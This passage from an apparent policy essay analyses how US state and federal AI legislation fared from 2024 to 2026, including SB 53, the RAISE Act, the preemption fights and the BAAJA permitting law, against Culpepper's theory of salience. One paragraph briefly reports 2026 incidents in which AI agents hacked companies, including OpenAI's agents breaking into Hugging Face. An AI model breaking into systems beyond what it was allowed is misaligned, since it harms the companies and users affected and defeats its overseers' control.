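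Newsom's later conduct suggests that the size threshold was not his main objection in 2024. On 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, he signed SB 53, also written by Scott Wiener. It too covers only the largest models, with the strictest duties on companies that earn more than $500 million a year. Wiener had dropped the parts that the industry disliked most, including developers' liability for catastrophic harm and the requirement that they be able to shut a model down. The remaining provisions are mostly about transparency, and require large developers to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers.

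Newsom had one other reason to change his mind: Wiener had rewritten SB 53 to follow a report that Newsom requested from a group of experts after the veto. The industry had also split, with Anthropic endorsing SB 53 and trade groups such as the Chamber of Progress lobbying against it. A weaker bill and a divided industry can explain why SB 53 succeeded, but greater salience can't, because SB 53 attracted much less public attention than SB 1047 had.

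New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. The legislature passed it by large majorities in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators amend it to resemble California's law. The amendments removed a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed the result. Both states' laws address catastrophic AI risk, but neither kept the strictest parts of the original bill, despite public support for stricter rules.

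Bills on everyday harms did not always do better. Newsom pointed out in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen bills on specific, known risks in the previous 30 days, but a California bill on discrimination by AI systems also failed in 2024. According to KQED, nearly 100 companies opposed it, including Blue Shield of California, Pfizer and the dating app company Bumble. A rule on how businesses use AI affects far more companies than a rule on a few laboratories, so it draws more opposition.

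### The attempts to override state laws

Many technology companies wanted Congress to block state AI laws and replace them with a single national standard. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Some legislators who voted for the bill had not noticed the clause. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she had not known about it and would have voted against the bill.

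In the Senate, Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated a five-year version with Ted Cruz, the clause's main supporter, and then abandoned it. She said the clause would let large technology companies exploit children, creators and conservatives. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it.

That margin exaggerates how many senators opposed the idea. The clause was lost once Blackburn withdrew, and Cruz himself voted to strike it. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* cites a May 2025 survey in which more than 70% of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators to have a role, but few voters are likely to have followed a clause in a budget bill. The pressure came mainly from organized groups, including 40 state attorneys general, 17 Republican governors, child safety campaigners and Nashville's musicians. State officials were protecting their own powers and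 would have had reason to object even if voters had opposed state regulation.

The vote therefore fits Culpepper's argument poorly, since large companies lost on an issue with low salience. His theory can still explain the result if we count the states as a rival lobby with unusually good access to senators. The companies' defeat also depended on harms to children and artists, which legislators could describe to voters in a sentence. Blackburn did not give losing control of AI as one of her reasons.

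Trump then tried to do much the same without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws. The order also barred states with "onerous" AI laws from some federal broadband funds. Schneier on Security calls this a gift to industry lobbyists against the will of voters in both parties. The polls support the claim about voters, but AI was then a minor issue for most of them, so Trump risked little by ignoring their views.

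The order and the threat behind it had some effect. In 2024, Colorado passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over the law. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the governor signed a weaker replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled.

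In February 2026, the White House wrote that it was "categorically opposed" to a bill by Utah Republican Doug Fiefia that would have required AI developers to publish safety plans, and the bill died in the state Senate. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%. Republican voters didn't punish him for defying the White House, though other issues may have decided the primary. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law the same year after a technology trade group had asked him to veto it, so a determined state could still legislate over industry opposition.

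Meanwhile, the proposals in Congress to override state laws became steadily narrower:

| Date | Proposal | Effect on state AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Blocks most of them for ten years |
| June 2025 | Blackburn and Cruz's compromise | Five years, with exceptions |
| June 2026 | Draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) | Three years |
| July 2026 | Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act | Blocks new duties on developers in three areas |
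| November 2026 | Trahan's revision of the FRONTIER Act | Overrides only laws weaker than the federal one |

The three areas are risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The dates in the last three rows come from Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

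The companies' position weakened as AI's salience rose, which Culpepper would expect, but two other causes contributed. The states were still lobbying hard, and in June 2026, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. Democrats then won the House in November, which gave Trahan less need to keep Obernolte's agreement, but they would probably have won without AI as an issue.

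### Data centers and the permitting law

During his campaign, Governor Greg Abbott announced that Texas would stop issuing new data center permits, the clearest example of a politician moving toward voters on an AI-related issue. No laboratory had endorsed such a policy, and AI agents hacking software companies would not explain a limit on data centers. The most plausible motive is that he feared losing. However, a governor's pause is easier to announce than a law and easier to undo.

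Congress responded to the anger over data centers less directly. In September 2026 a bipartisan group of senators introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act (BAAJA), which would speed up federal permits for energy and infrastructure projects and make data centers pay for the extra generation and power lines they need. That month, News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) reported that Congress was unlikely to act on the larger dangers of AI before the election, and that the one plausible step was a "relatively toothless" measure on electricity costs.

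The Senate voted to advance the bill six days after the election and passed it by 62 to 33. The House followed on 1 December by 249 to 176, and Trump signed it on 3 December. Senator Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, one of the Democrats who wrote it, said in a statement that "Americans asked for lower costs on election day" (UPR, *Trump signs “BAAJA” bill featuring sweeping federal reforms*, 2026). The White House also presented the law as an answer to voters' concerns about affordability (Neenan, *Trump Signs Bill to Speed Up Permitting for Energy and Broadband Projects*, 2026).

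Politicians in both parties cited the public this time. But the sponsors had written the bill before the election, so the election can explain at most how quickly it passed and by what margin. The savings are also modest, at $50 to $78 a year for each household by 2040, according to one estimate that Heinrich cited. By another estimate, data centers will pay about $55 billion toward transmission over a decade, about $35 billion more than under the old rules.

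The rest of the law may help the industry that voters were angry with. It shortens the time people have to challenge a project on environmental grounds, limits who can sue and makes it harder for courts to stop construction. Senator Ed Markey called it a "greased-up slip n' slide" for data center permits. Mother Jones' *Congress passes massive and controversial energy permitting bill* (2026) reports that clean energy companies, fossil fuel interests, infrastructure developers and labor organizations backed the bill, while many environmental groups opposed it. The major AI companies avoided public statements. House Democrats were also divided, with 46 voting for the bill and 165 against, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

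This fits a narrower version of Culpepper's argument. Voters notice their electricity bills, and the law requires more of companies there. Developers got what they wanted on the deadlines for lawsuits under environmental statutes, which voters are much less likely to follow. In polls, most voters had said they did not want a data center nearby, but the law gives them fewer ways to stop one.

### Laboratories, incidents and the White House accord

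Endorsement by AI laboratories explains the state laws on catastrophic risk well. SB 53 and the RAISE Act each became law in a form that at least one leading laboratory supported, while SB 1047 failed with OpenAI and Meta opposed. On this account, the companies' positions mattered more than majorities in polls. Public support may still have helped indirectly, if Anthropic expected regulation eventually and preferred mild rules.

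The hacking incidents of 2026 are a second candidate. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face. They had circulated their earlier draft in June, so the incident cannot have given them the idea, but it probably brought their proposal more attention. *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reports that by mid-September lawmakers were expressing more willingness to regulate AI development but had no quick way to do it.

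The White House accord of September 2026 owes more to elite concern than to voters or legislators. Trump signed it with Altman, Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. By then several of the executives had called for slower development. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes the accord as largely a set of voluntary measures, such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. Trump had encouraged "self-policing". Most voters had told pollsters that they preferred required government review, which the accord did not provide. With an election five weeks away, Trump may have wanted to be seen doing something about a subject that worried voters. He could do that without a law, because few voters would check the terms.

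### What the new Congress has announced

Since the election, politicians have cited voters as a reason to regulate AI far more often. Citing the exit poll, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) write in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that voters "appear to have handed lawmakers a mandate". The poll is weak evidence of a mandate, but many politicians now believe they have one, and politicians act on what they believe voters want.

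A letter from Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado shows how they connect voters' worries to catastrophic risk. On 19 November, Hickenlooper (2026) wrote to the two candidates for Democratic leader in the Senate that Americans were "desperately looking to Washington for leadership", especially on AI. As evidence he mentioned young people's careers, families' energy bills and farmers' water. The warning of a catastrophic incident in the same paragraph comes from "AI experts". Yet most of the remedies he proposes are for the experts' worries:

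- outside evaluation of AI models
- protection against cyberattacks and biological weapons
- clear rules that hold AI companies accountable
- possibly a ban on recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve themselves without human control

If other legislators reason this way, voters' fears about jobs and household bills could lead to laws meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, even though few voters asked for such laws. Katja Grace expected much the same.

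Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) sorts the proposed bills by subject, and they cover both catastrophic risk and everyday harms. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". A bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced development until a new federal agency exists. Representative Ted Lieu wants companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. For everyday harms, Senator Mark Warner proposes a fund to retrain workers and wants data centers to disclose their water and energy use, and other bills would make data centers pay all their energy costs.

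There was still no consensus in early December on which of these ideas should become law, AP reports. Democrats had also not decided whether to create a special committee on AI, and some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one because it would take subjects away from their committees. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI safety caucus with leaders from both parties.

The president's veto is a larger obstacle. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House, so they need four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, but 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans to override a veto. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, welcomes this because heavy regulation would have to survive the veto of a president who prefers a light touch. BAAJA cleared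 the Senate with two votes to spare, but it had Trump's enthusiastic support.

Republican senators may prove more willing than the president. Cruz, who had sought a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, said in November that he hoped the parties could find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk". National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* suggests that the Republicans' poor results could make the party reconsider its resistance. It still predicts that many proposals will not become law before the 2028 elections, and lists children's online safety and limits on chip exports as having the best chance.

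From January 2027, Democrats will be able to hold hearings and demand documents from AI companies without the president's signature. Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026) collects dozens of members' promises to do so. House committee leaders have already asked five AI companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. Hearings would also bring AI public attention, which Schumer's closed forums did not do in 2023.
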